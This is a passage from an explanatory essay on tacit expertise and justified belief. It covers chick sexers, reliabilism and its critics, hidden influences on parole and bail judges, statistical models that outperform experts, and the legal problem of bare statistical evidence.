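| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained, with the instruction sheet | 60.5% | 84% |
| Untrained, without the sheet | 59.0% | 54.1% |
| Professionals | 72% | – |

Biederman and Shiffrar also checked whether the untrained people and the professionals found the same pictures hard. They calculated the share of each group that judged each picture correctly, then correlated the two groups' results. A correlation of 1 would mean that the results rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 that they were unrelated. Before the instruction, the correlation was .21. Afterwards it was .82, higher than the .63 between the instructed people's own first and second attempts. Among those who never saw the sheet, the two attempts correlated at .87, so a second look alone doesn't much change which pictures people find difficult.

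The correlations are more informative than the scores, because any good rule would have raised the scores, but people who make the same mistakes are probably using the same rule. All five professionals called one of the females a male, apparently because the photograph made her hollow bead look as if it bulged. The professionals also got every picture of the most common types right without being able to smell the chicks, so the story that sexers work by smell is probably a myth.

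The experiment had weaknesses. The two untrained groups came from different universities, so the researchers hadn't assigned people to them at random. The researchers also tested their rule on the same pictures they had used to work it out, so it might do less well on new ones. Only five professionals took part. But it's hard to believe that any of this explains a rise of more than 20 points in a minute, when the other group got slightly worse.

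The professionals, who were right 99.4 per cent of the time at work, scored only 72 per cent on the pictures, lower than students who had just read a sheet of instructions. This was partly because the pictures overrepresented rare types. When Biederman and Shiffrar weighted each picture by how common its type was in a sample of 10,000 chicks, the professionals' expected score rose to 84.1 per cent, against 89.8 per cent for the instructed students. The researchers guess that the rest of the gap came from using photographs. A sexer who is unsure about a live chick can vary the pressure of her fingers and watch the bead change shape, which she can't do with a picture.

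### What the instructions left out

So for much of this skill, "cannot be stated" meant that nobody had stated it clearly. The professionals had learned by sorting live chicks while experts checked their work. None remembered seeing a diagram, and none had seen pictures like those Biederman and Shiffrar used. Horsey describes a similar difficulty in Britain in 1940, when the country urgently needed people who could identify aircraft. Some enthusiasts were very good at it but didn't know how they had learned or how to teach others, and the training centres had to develop their courses largely by trial and error.

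The students still weren't ready to work as sexers after the minute's instruction. They had no practice handling chicks, and they would have struggled with the rare types that had taken the professionals years to learn. One sexer put the number of types at 45 for each sex, while another had heard there were over a thousand. Biederman and Shiffrar suspect that where the shape of the bead is unclear, sexers recognise the particular type and use whatever feature distinguishes males from females within it. The two researchers thought an album of rare types would speed up the learning, but didn't test this.

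The rule about the bead still rests on a basic judgement, since the student has to see that the bead is round. Biederman and Shiffrar had a good reason to choose roundness, because a bulge looks like a bulge from almost any angle, whereas apparent size and length change with the viewpoint. They replaced a judgement that takes years to learn with one that nearly everyone can already make. The experiment therefore does not refute Polanyi's stronger claim that all knowledge rests on tacit knowledge.

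Horsey argues that expert recognition generally works through particular features, even when it feels like taking in the whole at once. People often said yes to "rows" when experimenters asked them whether a word on a screen was a flower. This suggests that they had turned the letters into sounds without noticing, although most readers think they recognise words whole. Bird-watchers identify distant birds by a general impression that they call "jizz", and they prefer to confirm it by other means. Horsey tells of a crowd that gathered to see a wading bird whose jizz nobody recognised. When it came close, they saw that it was a very common species that had lost its tail.

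### Goldman's reliabilism

The professionals would still have been right about 994 chicks in every thousand if Biederman had never met Carlson. Alvin Goldman's *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979) offers a theory on which that accuracy could be enough to justify their beliefs. In the theory's simplest form, as Beddor states it in *Reliabilism and its Rivals* (2026), a belief is justified if and only if a reliable process produced it.

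Goldman started from examples of good ways to form beliefs, such as perception, memory and sound reasoning, which usually lead to the truth, and bad ones, such as wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation, which often lead to error. He didn't say exactly how reliable a process has to be, since the ordinary idea of justification is also vague, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) puts the minimum well above 50 per cent. On this theory, people should care about having justified beliefs because such beliefs are likely to be true. The theory also explains why having good evidence isn't enough. Beddor imagines that Hercule Poirot has a pile of clues against the groundskeeper but believes he is guilty only because a ouija board said so. The clues support Poirot's belief, but it isn't justified, because he formed it through an unreliable process.

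On this theory, the sexer doesn't have to know how she tells males from females, or even that she is good at it. Philosophers call such views *externalist*. An *internalist* holds that she must be aware of what justifies her belief, or able to become aware of it by reflecting.

Internalists have argued that justification doesn't require reliability. They imagine someone whom an evil demon gives a lifetime of perfectly convincing illusions. Her senses are unreliable, but it seems reasonable for her to believe them, because she has the same experiences as everyone else. A hatchery could put a trainee in a similar position by marking her mistakes as correct. Some reliabilists reply that such a person is blameless but not justified, and others that justification depends on how reliable a process is in normal conditions. The trainee does seem to deserve some credit that a guesser doesn't, but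 she still shouldn't be sorting chicks, because her judgements are unreliable.

### Norman and Truetemp

The best-known objections hold instead that reliability isn't sufficient for justification. In 1980 Laurence BonJour described Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence about whether he or anyone else has this power. One day Norman finds himself believing that the President is in New York, and he is right. Simple reliabilism implies that his belief is justified.

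BonJour argues that Norman's belief about where the President is is irrational and irresponsible, whether or not Norman believes he is clairvoyant. If he does believe it, he has no reason to, so it can't support his belief about the President. If he doesn't, then as far as he can tell he has no way of knowing where the President is, and he ought to dismiss the idea as a hunch.

In Keith Lehrer's 1990 example, a surgeon secretly implants a device in Mr Truetemp's head that measures the air temperature and makes him think of the correct figure. In Beddor's telling, Truetemp comes to believe that it is exactly 74.5 degrees outside and doesn't check this against anything else. He is as reliable as a good thermometer but has no idea why he believes what he does.

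Zalabardo, in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, replies that BonJour's argument relies on a highly questionable view of what it takes to be rational and responsible. The complaint is fair if BonJour requires everyone to have an argument for the reliability of every faculty they use, since no infant and few adults could meet that requirement. But Norman still seems to be doing something wrong, and reliabilists need to explain what it is.

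Goldman's 1986 explanation is that a real Norman would have evidence against his clairvoyance. If he had such a power, he would surely have noticed by now that his unexplained beliefs kept turning out to be true. Truetemp likewise knows that people can't normally sense the temperature to a tenth of a degree. Beddor tests this explanation by imagining Norman as a baby who believes by sight that his mother is at the crib and by clairvoyance that his father is in the kitchen. The baby has had no chance to learn that clairvoyance is suspicious, and Beddor is inclined to call both beliefs justified. Other people may not share his intuition, but the baby seems less unreasonable than the adult.

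So most reliabilists require both that the process be reliable and that nothing available to the believer count decisively against the belief, as Goldman already did in 1979. Philosophers call such a contrary consideration a *defeater*. For example, a gallery visitor sees a red sculpture and believes that it is red. Then an attendant mistakenly tells her that it is white and lit by red lights. Her eyesight is as good as before and the sculpture really is red, but she is no longer justified in believing that it is red just because it looks red.

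It is hard to define a defeater without using the idea of justification, which the theory is supposed to explain. Goldman proposed that a belief is defeated if the person could have also used another reliable process, such as believing the attendant, and would then have given up the belief. Beddor points out that the attendant may still be generally reliable after the gallery's curator has explained that the attendant is thinking of a different exhibition. The visitor's belief would then still be defeated by Goldman's definition, although she now has every reason to trust her eyes again. One could say that a belief is defeated only if the person *should* have used the other process, but then "should" needs explaining. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to reduce justification to facts about reliability. It matters less for deciding whether to trust a sexer, since people can often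 recognise a warning without being able to define one.

Other philosophers require the believer to have positive evidence as well as an absence of defeaters. Juan Comesaña suggested that Norman's belief isn't justified because he doesn't base it on any evidence. But someone can have evidence without knowing what it shows. Comesaña later gave the example of a trainee doctor who sees symptoms that only one disease could cause, but hasn't studied them and doesn't know what they mean. Biederman and Shiffrar's students were in nearly the same position before they read the sheet. The beads they saw were the same as afterwards, but they didn't yet know what a round one meant.

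Unlike Norman and Truetemp, real sexers have evidence that they are reliable. Star points out that they get constant feedback from their employers, and so "Chicken-sexers know they are reliable". They can't explain how they recognise a male, but they can say that they are nearly always right, which is a reason that even an internalist could accept. This weakens the philosophers' example. A real counterpart to Norman would be a trainee who has become highly accurate but has never been told her results. Goldman's second requirement would probably count against her too, because she knows that most people can't sex chicks and that beginners make many mistakes, and she has no grounds for thinking herself an exception. Reliabilists and their critics can therefore agree about both her and the experienced sexer who has seen her own results.

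### Which process?

Reliability is a property of a kind of process, but the process behind any single judgement belongs to many kinds. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman pressed this objection, known as the *generality problem*, in 1998. Suppose that a sexer sorts 1,000 chicks. She gets all 980 chicks of common types right, but only 14 of the 20 of rare types. Four of those 20 belong to one particularly awkward type, and she gets only one of the four right. She then correctly judges that another chick of the awkward type is male. How reliable was the process she used?

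| Description of the process | Correct | Reliability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sexing chicks | 994 of 1,000 | 99.4% |
| Sexing chicks of rare types | 14 of 20 | 70% |
| Sexing chicks of this type | 1 of 4 | 25% |

All three descriptions are accurate, but the first makes her belief look justified and the third makes it look worse than a guess. Reliabilists cannot simply choose the narrowest description. One that fitted only this chick, on this occasion, would give a reliability of 100 per cent because she happened to be right. Every true belief would then be justified. The real professionals' scores varied just as widely between the hatchery, the full set of pictures and the one misleading photograph.

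One reply appeals to how people ordinarily describe the way someone formed a belief. The philosopher Martin Jönsson showed people clips from the television series *CSI* in which a character reached a conclusion, and asked how the character had reached it. For 12 of the 16 clips, more than half the participants chose the same verb. Other participants rated how reliable the process was, and their ratings closely matched a further group's ratings of how justified the belief was. This is decent evidence that people tend to agree on a description, but that description may be too broad. Most people would say that the sexer decided "by looking", which covers both the chicks she always gets right and those she usually gets wrong.

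Jack Lyons draws on cognitive science instead. He would describe the process by the steps the brain goes through and whatever systematically affects how well they work, such as the lighting and how the person divides her attention. This is more promising for the sexer because it would distinguish photographs from live chicks, and perhaps clear beads from unclear ones. But nobody yet knows the steps in enough detail to calculate a figure.

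Goldman later argued that people don't need a full description of a technique to judge it reliable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who watches a friend sink more than 80 per cent of her basketball shots can conclude that her technique is reliable, even if he couldn't describe it. That seems right, and it's roughly how hatcheries came to trust their sexers. However, he can rely on that rate only while she keeps taking similar shots, and to know which shots are similar he needs some idea of what makes a shot difficult.

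The right description also seems to depend on how the judgement will be used. A hatchery that employs a sexer for a whole season can reasonably go by the 99.4 per cent. A breeder who needs to know the sex of this one awkward chick should go by the 25 per cent, if he can find it out, and get a second opinion. This doesn't rescue the original theory, since Goldman wanted to say whether a belief was justified regardless of who needed it, but it is a workable way to use a record of someone's accuracy.

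### The sexer and the hatchery

Robert Brandom, in *Insights and Blindspots of Reliabilism* (1998), accepted that a person may know something without being able to give reasons for it. But he argued that when other people call a chick sexer reliable, they endorse an inference from "she believes that this chick is male" to "this chick is male". The sexer may have no reason to offer, but anyone who credits her with knowledge has one, which is that she reliably gets this right. Brandom concluded that there can be individual experts who can't give reasons, but that there couldn't be a whole community in which nobody ever gave or assessed them.

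He also thought that facts about probabilities alone can't settle whether someone is reliable. Suppose a traveller sees a real barn in a county full of convincing fakes, in a state where fakes are rare. Whether he counts as a good judge of barns depends on whether we consider only the county or the whole state. Zalabardo (2017), in *Inferentialism and knowledge*, replies that this doesn't threaten theories that define knowledge by conditional probabilities, roughly how likely the person would be to hold the belief if it were true and if it were false. Even if Zalabardo is right, anyone measuring those probabilities still has to decide which situations to include.

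A reliabilist could object that the sexer would be just as accurate if nobody had ever vouched for her. She would, but Brandom's point is more convincing as a condition on relying on her. The manager of a hatchery, who may be unable to tell a male chick from a female one, can reason like this:

- Checks have shown that this sexer is right about 99.4 per cent of the chicks she sorts here.
- Today's chicks are of the usual kinds, and she is working in the usual way.
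- She has put this chick in the tray for males.
- So this chick is very probably male.

The manager has what Wright calls input-rationality, since he draws a conclusion from reasons he already has, none of which concerns the bead. The sexer decides by looking, and if she knows her record, she can use it as a reason to trust what she sees. If she notices that the chick is of a type she often gets wrong, she has a reason for doubt that the manager lacks. Unless she tells him, he may be justified in believing that the chick is male while she is not. Some philosophers now defend relying on opaque computer systems with an argument like the manager's, a view called computational reliabilism. Courts have to decide whether figures like the sexer's record could ever justify a verdict against one person.

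The argument depends on somebody having checked the sexer's work by other means. The philosopher Jonathan Vogel imagined a driver, Roxanne, who has no independent evidence that her fuel gauge works. She reads "full", concludes that the tank is full, and counts the reading as correct. However often she repeats this, she learns nothing about whether the gauge is accurate. A sexer who counted her own verdicts as correct would likewise learn nothing about her accuracy. Agreement among sexers is better evidence, but Star notes that if none of them heard how their chicks turned out, they might all be making the same mistake. Biederman and Shiffrar's five professionals did so with the female in the misleading photograph. When sexers at the hatcheries disagreed about a chick, they sometimes cut it open to check its sex organs.

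Even an independent check can miss mistakes. Sexers told Biederman and Shiffrar that one way to hide a possible mistake was to classify a doubtful chick as male. This presumably worked because hatcheries paid less attention to the birds they were getting rid of. Suppose a sexer has ten doubtful chicks in a thousand, half of them female, and puts all ten in with the males. If the hatchery checks only the female tray, it will miss all five mistakes and lose five laying hens.

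## Parole and bail judges: hidden influences on human decisions

Judges, unlike chick sexers, have to give reasons for their decisions. A judge who refuses a prisoner parole may say that the prisoner has been in prison twice before. That is a good reason to refuse, but something else may have led the judge to do so, possibly without the judge knowing it.

### The Israeli parole boards

In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) looked for an influence of this kind in 1,112 rulings that eight Israeli judges made on 50 days over ten months. The judges sat on two parole boards that handled about 40 per cent of the country's parole requests. Each judge heard between 14 and 35 cases a day, spent about six minutes on each, and took two meal breaks, which split the day into three sessions.

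At the start of a session, the judges ruled in favour of about 65 per cent of prisoners. The figure fell steadily to almost zero by the end, then returned to about 65 per cent after the break. All eight judges were more generous at the start of a session than at the end. The pattern remained after the researchers allowed for the seriousness of the crime, the time served, previous prison terms and whether the prisoner had a rehabilitation programme to go to. The researchers suggested that making one decision after another tires judges, who then take the easier option of leaving the prisoner where he is. Refusals did seem easier, since they took 5.2 minutes on average against 7.4 for favourable rulings.

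The study became famous, and critics soon found problems with it. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard interviewed people who took part in the hearings, including a judge, and reported that prisoners without lawyers usually went last in a session. Such prisoners are less likely to get parole anyway. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline persisted when they controlled for lawyers. But Glöckner (2016) points out in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* that they didn't say whether the decline was still as steep.

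Glöckner raised a subtler objection by simulating a perfectly rational judge whose favourable rulings fell steeply during each session, although the time of day never affected how she decided a case. The judge hears cases in random order and likes to stop after about an hour. If the next case looks long, she takes her break first. Favourable rulings take longer, so she disproportionately postpones cases that she will grant. With five minutes left, she has time for 46 per cent of the cases she would refuse but only 12 per cent of those she would grant. Refusals therefore become more common towards the end of the session, and the postponed grants go to the top of the next one.

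This simulated judge needs some idea of how long the next case will take, but Danziger and colleagues say the real judges knew nothing about a case until it began. Without that foresight, the simulated fall was only about 15 percentage points, and it arose partly because Glöckner followed the original researchers in dropping the last 5 per cent of cases. His simulations also started from about 45 per cent, not 65. He concluded that planning could account for a fall of 15 to 45 points, which is much of the observed fall but not all of it.

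For *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (2025), Meier, Levav and colleagues, who include two of the original researchers, collected 804 more rulings from the same setting. The share of prisoners who got parole fell from about 60 per cent to about 30 per cent over a session. Prisoners heard later were less likely to have lawyers, but the share fell both for those with lawyers and for those without. After adjusting for legal representation and most of the factors judges must consider by law, the researchers estimated that each place further back in the session lowered a prisoner's chance of parole by about 1.4 percentage points. They also tested Glöckner's explanation. If it were the main one, cases should be longer at the start of a session, but they weren't noticeably longer. Leaving out the last three cases made the effect smaller but didn't remove it.

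Outsiders can't check this, because the researchers had to promise the courts not to share the data. Still, a prisoner's place in the queue probably did affect his chances, though much less than the original graph suggests. It is far less clear that food or rest had anything to do with it. In *Pretrial release judgments and decision fatigue*, Shroff and Vamvourellis (2022) found that release rates at bail hearings in a large urban court system declined modestly in the hours before lunch and dinner. But the rates didn't recover after the meal, as they should have if the judges had just been hungry or tired.

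### What people say about their choices

In the parole study, Danziger and colleagues also surveyed lawyers and board members, and none of them seemed to know that the order of cases mattered. Those surveyed expected factors such as the gravity of the offence to matter, but gravity made no clear difference to the 1,112 rulings. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson had described mistakes like these in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977).

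In one experiment, the researchers laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best. Forty per cent chose the pair on the far right, and only 12 per cent the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the researchers asked whether position could have had an effect, almost everyone denied it. In another experiment, students who had memorised the words "ocean" and "moon" as a pair were about twice as likely as others to name Tide when asked for a detergent. They explained that their mothers used Tide, or that they liked the box.

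Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain their choices are often working out what would plausibly make someone choose as they did, rather than observing what happened in their own minds. One piece of evidence is that people who had only heard an experiment described tended to give the same explanations as those who had taken part.

Ben Newell and David Shanks objected in 2014 that the shoppers probably looked at the stockings from left to right and kept switching to the latest pair as long as it seemed no worse. If so, a shopper who said "this pair felt softer" may have been describing her comparison accurately, and position mattered only because it determined which pair she touched last. This is a good objection to the idea that people have no access to their reasons, but the shopper was still wrong to say that position made no difference. The mistake was harmless in her case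 because the pairs were equally good.

Researchers have also tested whether the reasons judges give match the causes of their decisions. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a real appeal from an international tribunal. The judges saw different versions of the case, which varied a weak precedent and some legally irrelevant facts about the defendant. Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more than these facts. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rates at which the judges upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45 per cent between the two defendants. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and never mentioned the defendant's characteristics.

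Thirty-two judges spread over four versions is a small sample, and a later experiment casts doubt on the result. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges a car accident case and found no evidence that sympathy for one side influenced the judges, and at best weak evidence that the law did.

Judges may also leave respectable influences out of their written reasons. Chinese courts forbid judges to cite earlier decisions as the basis for a ruling, and most judges say that such decisions hardly affect them. In an experiment by Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2021), Chinese judges spent more time reading earlier cases than statutes, and the cases seemed to influence their rulings significantly, but the judges rarely mentioned them in their reasons. This influence may not be general, since *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann et al., 2021) found no effect of precedent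 among 299 judges from seven countries, including China. Whether or not it is, written reasons are an unreliable guide to what the judges read, and an even less reliable guide to what influenced them.

### Goldberg's model of the clinician

If experts are inconsistent in ways they don't notice, a formula that imitates them might do better than they do. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg tested this in *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970). Twenty-nine clinicians had looked at 861 psychiatric patients' scores on a personality questionnaire and rated how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each clinician, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the scores that best predicted that clinician's ratings, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. The formulas still matched the diagnoses slightly better than the clinicians did, with an average correlation of .31 compared with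 .28.

An invented example shows how a copy could outperform the original. A psychologist rates how ill her patients are by adding up two test scores. Without noticing, she adds two points to every rating in the morning, when she is gloomy, and takes two points off in the afternoon, when she is cheerful.

| Patient | Time | Test 1 | Test 2 | Her rating | Formula's rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
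| Ana | Morning | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Ben | Morning | 4 | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| Carl | Afternoon | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Dina | Afternoon | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

Someone who knows only the scores and her ratings can look for the formula that best fits the ratings. The two patients who scored 4 on the first test got an average rating of 7, and the two who scored 2 got an average of 5. Two extra points on the test went with two extra points in the rating, so the test has a weight of 1. The same calculation gives the second test a weight of 1. The best formula is therefore "Test 1 + Test 2", which is the psychologist's own method without her moods. The moods cancel out because they are unrelated to the scores. She rated Ana as more ill than Carl and Dina, who had higher totals. If higher totals do indicate worse illness, the formula puts the patients in the correct order, unlike her ratings.

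The formula uses only the scores, so it would also discard any real insight she had, such as noticing that Ana's hands were shaking. Goldberg's clinicians saw only the scores, so a formula would discard less of their insight. They might still have been good at spotting complicated patterns in the scores, but if so, that skill helped them less than consistency would have.

Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan showed in 1974 that, on the same data, formulas with random weights did about as well (.30), provided that each score counted in the right direction. The formulas' success therefore didn't depend on capturing the clinicians' skill at weighing the evidence. Giving every score the same weight did better still (.34). The clinicians' useful knowledge seems to have been mostly about which scores mattered and in which direction. All of these figures are modest, and a gain from .28 to .31 wouldn't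 help many patients, but it does show that part of what experts add to a simple rule can be error.

### The New York bail study

Bail hearings offer a much larger test. In New York City, judges decide whether to jail or release defendants before trial by predicting whether they would fail to appear in court, according to Rambachan and Ludwig's *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (2024). In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained an algorithm to make the same prediction using the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, but not race. Their data covered about 555,000 cases from 2008 to 2013. The judges had released about 74 per cent of the defendants, and about 15 per cent of those released had failed to appear.

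The judges had released nearly half of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1 per cent, and 56 per cent of those released failed to appear in court. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that if the city had followed the algorithm's ranking, it could have had about 25 per cent fewer failures to appear while jailing the same number of people, or jailed about 42 per cent fewer people with no increase in failures to appear.

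The main difficulty with these estimates is that nobody knows whether the jailed defendants would have come to court if released. Suppose two defendants have the same age, charge and record, but the judge overhears one telling his lawyer that he is leaving town, and jails him. The file doesn't mention the remark, so the algorithm treats him as being as safe as the other man, who was released and came back. If judges often notice such things, the defendants they jail are riskier to release than they look on paper, and an algorithm that released them would do worse than predicted.

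Kleinberg and colleagues got round part of this problem by using differences in strictness between judges, to whom the court assigns cases more or less by chance. They took the defendants whom the most lenient judges had released and let the algorithm "jail" the riskiest until its release rate matched that of a stricter judge. The remaining defendants had all actually been released, so the researchers knew how they had behaved. They had missed court dates less often than the defendants whom the stricter judges released. This is strong evidence that the algorithm would choose better than the stricter judges which additional defendants to jail. The comparison can't show what would happen if the city released people whom even the lenient judges had jailed, so the 42 per cent figure depends more heavily on assumptions.

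Judges may also have had other aims, such as preventing violence or not leaving a child without a parent. New York law at the time required them to consider only the risk of non-appearance, but they may not have followed it. So an algorithm could predict non-appearance better than judges without making better decisions overall.

Kleinberg and colleagues built a model of the judges' own decisions and, like Goldberg's model, it did better than the people it was based on. The judges' departures from their usual practice, whether prompted by a look in the defendant's eyes or a bad morning, apparently did more harm than good on average. Individual judges differ, though. In a 2023 study by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, judges could see an algorithm's recommendation and override it. About 90 per cent of them did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, but the other 10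 per cent did better, presumably because they knew something that the file left out. In New York, Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20 per cent of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting who would fail to appear, even allowing for private information and for differences in how much they minded jailing people. This claim is more cautious than the headline figures from 2018 and better supported.

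### Does an irrelevant cause undermine a belief?

Suppose one of the Israeli judges reads the parole studies. Yesterday she refused a prisoner parole because she believed he wasn't ready for release. She now suspects she believed this partly because his case was the last before lunch. Does she have to give up the belief?

Philosophers usually discuss this with an example from G. A. Cohen, who studied at Oxford and came to accept a distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact. He later realised that he would probably have rejected it if he had gone to Harvard, though his choice of university has no bearing on whether the distinction is sound. Roger White argued in *You Just Believe That Because…* (2010) that such a discovery isn't in itself a reason to abandon a belief. It matters only if it reveals a further problem, such as disagreement among equally capable people or an unreliable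 process behind the belief. This must be right, since harmless irrelevant causes are common. A tourist who enters a museum to get out of the rain may learn there that Rembrandt died in 1669, and she has no reason to doubt it just because the rain led her to believe it.

Katia Vavova, in *Irrelevant Influences* (2018), offered a principle for separating the harmless cases from the others. Roughly, people should lose confidence in a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. "Independent" means that they have to set aside the belief and the reasoning that led to it. The judge therefore can't dismiss the studies by saying that the prisoner obviously wasn't ready, because that judgement is the one in question. But Vavova doesn't require people to prove independently that they are right. If she did, they would have to doubt everything, since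 nobody can show that their senses or their reasoning are sound without using them.

The judge's answer then depends on the size of the effect. On the adjusted estimate by Meier and colleagues, if 60 of 100 prisoners would get parole at the start of a session, about 46 of 100 similar prisoners would get it ten places later. If a late place only ever makes judges stricter, 14 of the 54 late refusals, or about a quarter, would have been grants at the start of the session. This gives the judge a good independent reason for some doubt, and a much better one than she would have in the courts that Shroff and Vamvourellis studied, where the decline was modest.

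But the calculation doesn't show that the 14 refusals were mistakes. The judges may have been too lenient early on, or the cases may have been so close that either ruling was reasonable. Meier and colleagues found that each place further back raised a prisoner's chance of returning to prison by about one percentage point, apparently because prisoners who got parole reoffended less. If the purpose of parole is to keep people from returning to prison, this suggests that the late refusals were worse decisions than the early grants.

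She still shouldn't automatically reverse yesterday's ruling. If the prisoner had a long record and had behaved badly, she would very likely have refused him at nine in the morning too. She should reread the file when she is fresh, preferably mixed in with others so that she doesn't remember her decision. If she reaches the same view, she can keep it with a clear conscience. If she can't decide, she has learned that something other than the file made her confident yesterday.

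White and Vavova write about belief, but a ruling must also be fair to the person it affects. If a prisoner's case was so close that either outcome was reasonable, the judge may have made no error in refusing him parole. He can still object that he lost several months of freedom because of his place in the queue, much as Montana's drivers could object to a speed limit that varied with the officer.

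### The double-standard debate

John Zerilli and colleagues argued in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that people often apply a double standard by insisting that a machine shouldn't decide anything important unless someone can explain how it works. People accept a judge's stated reasons without asking what went on in the judge's brain, although psychologists have shown that such reasons can be wrong about what caused a decision. Zerilli and colleagues think people should require only the same everyday kind of explanation for a machine's decisions.

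Supporters of automation often cite the hungry judges effect. Chatziathanasiou (2022), in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, objects that the effect is too doubtful to support their case, and he is right that nobody should justify software by citing a fall in favourable rulings from 65 per cent to zero. However, the double-standard argument doesn't depend on so large an effect. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2017), in *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers*, reviewed a wide range of experiments and field studies and concluded that several factors outside the law influence judges.

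The philosopher Uwe Peters accepts that people sometimes invent their reasons after the fact, but he argues that giving a reason is also a commitment. A manager who says she turned down an applicant for lack of experience will face awkward questions if she hires someone equally inexperienced the next day, so she will tend to make experience count from then on. Even if her reason was false when she gave it, it becomes true of her later decisions, and other people can use it to predict them. Programs that explain an opaque system's outputs typically have no such effect, because they don't change the system they describe. Peters concludes that human decisions are sometimes more transparent than a machine's.

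His evidence includes experiments in which researchers asked people to pick the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Most didn't notice the switch and gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. When they chose between the same two faces again, they tended to pick the one they had been tricked into defending. In a similar experiment about political opinions, the change in people's views was still there a week later, especially among those who had given reasons for the view wrongly attributed to them.

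Giving reasons can change what people do afterwards, but the parole boards suggest that it often won't remove hidden influences. The judges had been on the bench for more than 22 years on average and wrote a verdict in each case, yet the order of cases still seems to have affected them. Their reasons probably left too much room for discretion. A judge can refuse one prisoner parole because he has been in prison twice before, and grant it to another with the same record because he has a good rehabilitation plan. She can sincerely stand by both reasons and apply them every day, while the time of day determines which one outweighs the other.

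Peters also expects people to complain when someone's decisions don't match their stated reasons, and he takes the rarity of such complaints as a sign that those reasons are mostly accurate. In Israel nobody complained about the order of cases, but that was because nobody had noticed it. The lawyers waited in a separate room and couldn't see how the previous prisoners had fared.

Experiments in China give Peters some support. In Liu (2018), *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, judges who had to write their reasons before deciding were significantly less affected by a biasing stimulus than judges who decided straight away. However, making judges wait before deciding had a similar effect, so the benefit may have come from the extra time to think. When judges delegated the writing, as many do to their clerks, their biases grew stronger. Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing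 Biased Judicial Decisions*, found that judges under an improper influence can use a range of legal techniques to justify the result. These findings concern the case being decided. Peters's claim is about later cases, and nobody seems to have tested it with judges.

His reply is most convincing when the stated reason works like a criterion. If the manager says that she never hires anyone with less than two years' experience, she has committed herself to a rule, and any rejected applicant can point out if she breaks it. She commits herself to very little if she says only that experience was one of the things she considered. Most of the reasons that judges give for hard decisions likewise only name things they considered.

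Demanding more of machines is also practical, because they are easier to test. An engineer can give a bail algorithm the same file twice, changing only the defendant's age, and see whether the answer changes. This won't catch every problem, since networks that read X-rays have relied on cues that nobody thought to vary, and language models that state their own reasons raise different difficulties. But nobody can run this test on a judge, because she would remember the first hearing. Researchers have to compare hundreds of her rulings on different people and then argue about whether the cases were really alike.

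## A verdict on statistics alone: accurate but not justified

In the parole studies, a prisoner whom the board refused late in a session has perhaps a one in four chance of having lost his parole because of his place in the queue, but the figures do not show whether he did. Courts face the same difficulty when the only evidence against a defendant is a proportion.

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen made the problem famous in 1977 with an imaginary rodeo. The organisers count 1,000 people in the seats, but only 499 paid to get in. They issued no tickets, so nobody can show one. They pick one spectator at random, say John, and sue him as a gatecrasher. Since 501 of the 1,000 didn't pay, the probability that John didn't is 50.1 per cent. In a civil case, the person suing normally has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not, so it seems John should lose. The organisers could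 then sue the other 999 on the same evidence, win every time, and collect 1,000 admission fees on top of the 499 they already have.

People react in the same way when the probability is much higher, so the narrow margin isn't the problem. Suppose 100 prisoners are exercising in a yard when 99 of them attack a guard. Security footage shows one man refusing to join in, but nobody can identify him. A prosecutor charges Jones, who was in the yard and so has a 99 per cent probability of being guilty. Lawyers disagree about whether "beyond reasonable doubt" corresponds to any number, but *Bare statistical evidence and the legitimacy of software-based judicial decisions* (Schmidt, Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Köhl, 2023) puts it at around 90 to 95 per cent if it does. Most people still think it would be wrong to convict Jones.

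They accept less from a witness. Suppose that a woman says she saw John climb the fence, and that she is right 70 per cent of the time about such things, whether or not the person climbed. Combining her testimony with the count gives

(0.501 × 0.7) ÷ (0.501 × 0.7 + 0.499 × 0.3) ≈ 0.70.

John would probably lose. But if there were no witness and only 300 of the 1,000 spectators had paid, the probability that he had not paid would also be 70 per cent, and most people would want him to win.

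A policy of believing every prisoner in the yard guilty would be right 99 times in 100, which is enough to justify the belief under the simplest form of reliabilism. It is also fine to believe that Jones probably took part, and a new guard would be wise to keep an eye on him. But we still need to explain why a court should want something more before it punishes him.

### What the statistics might lack

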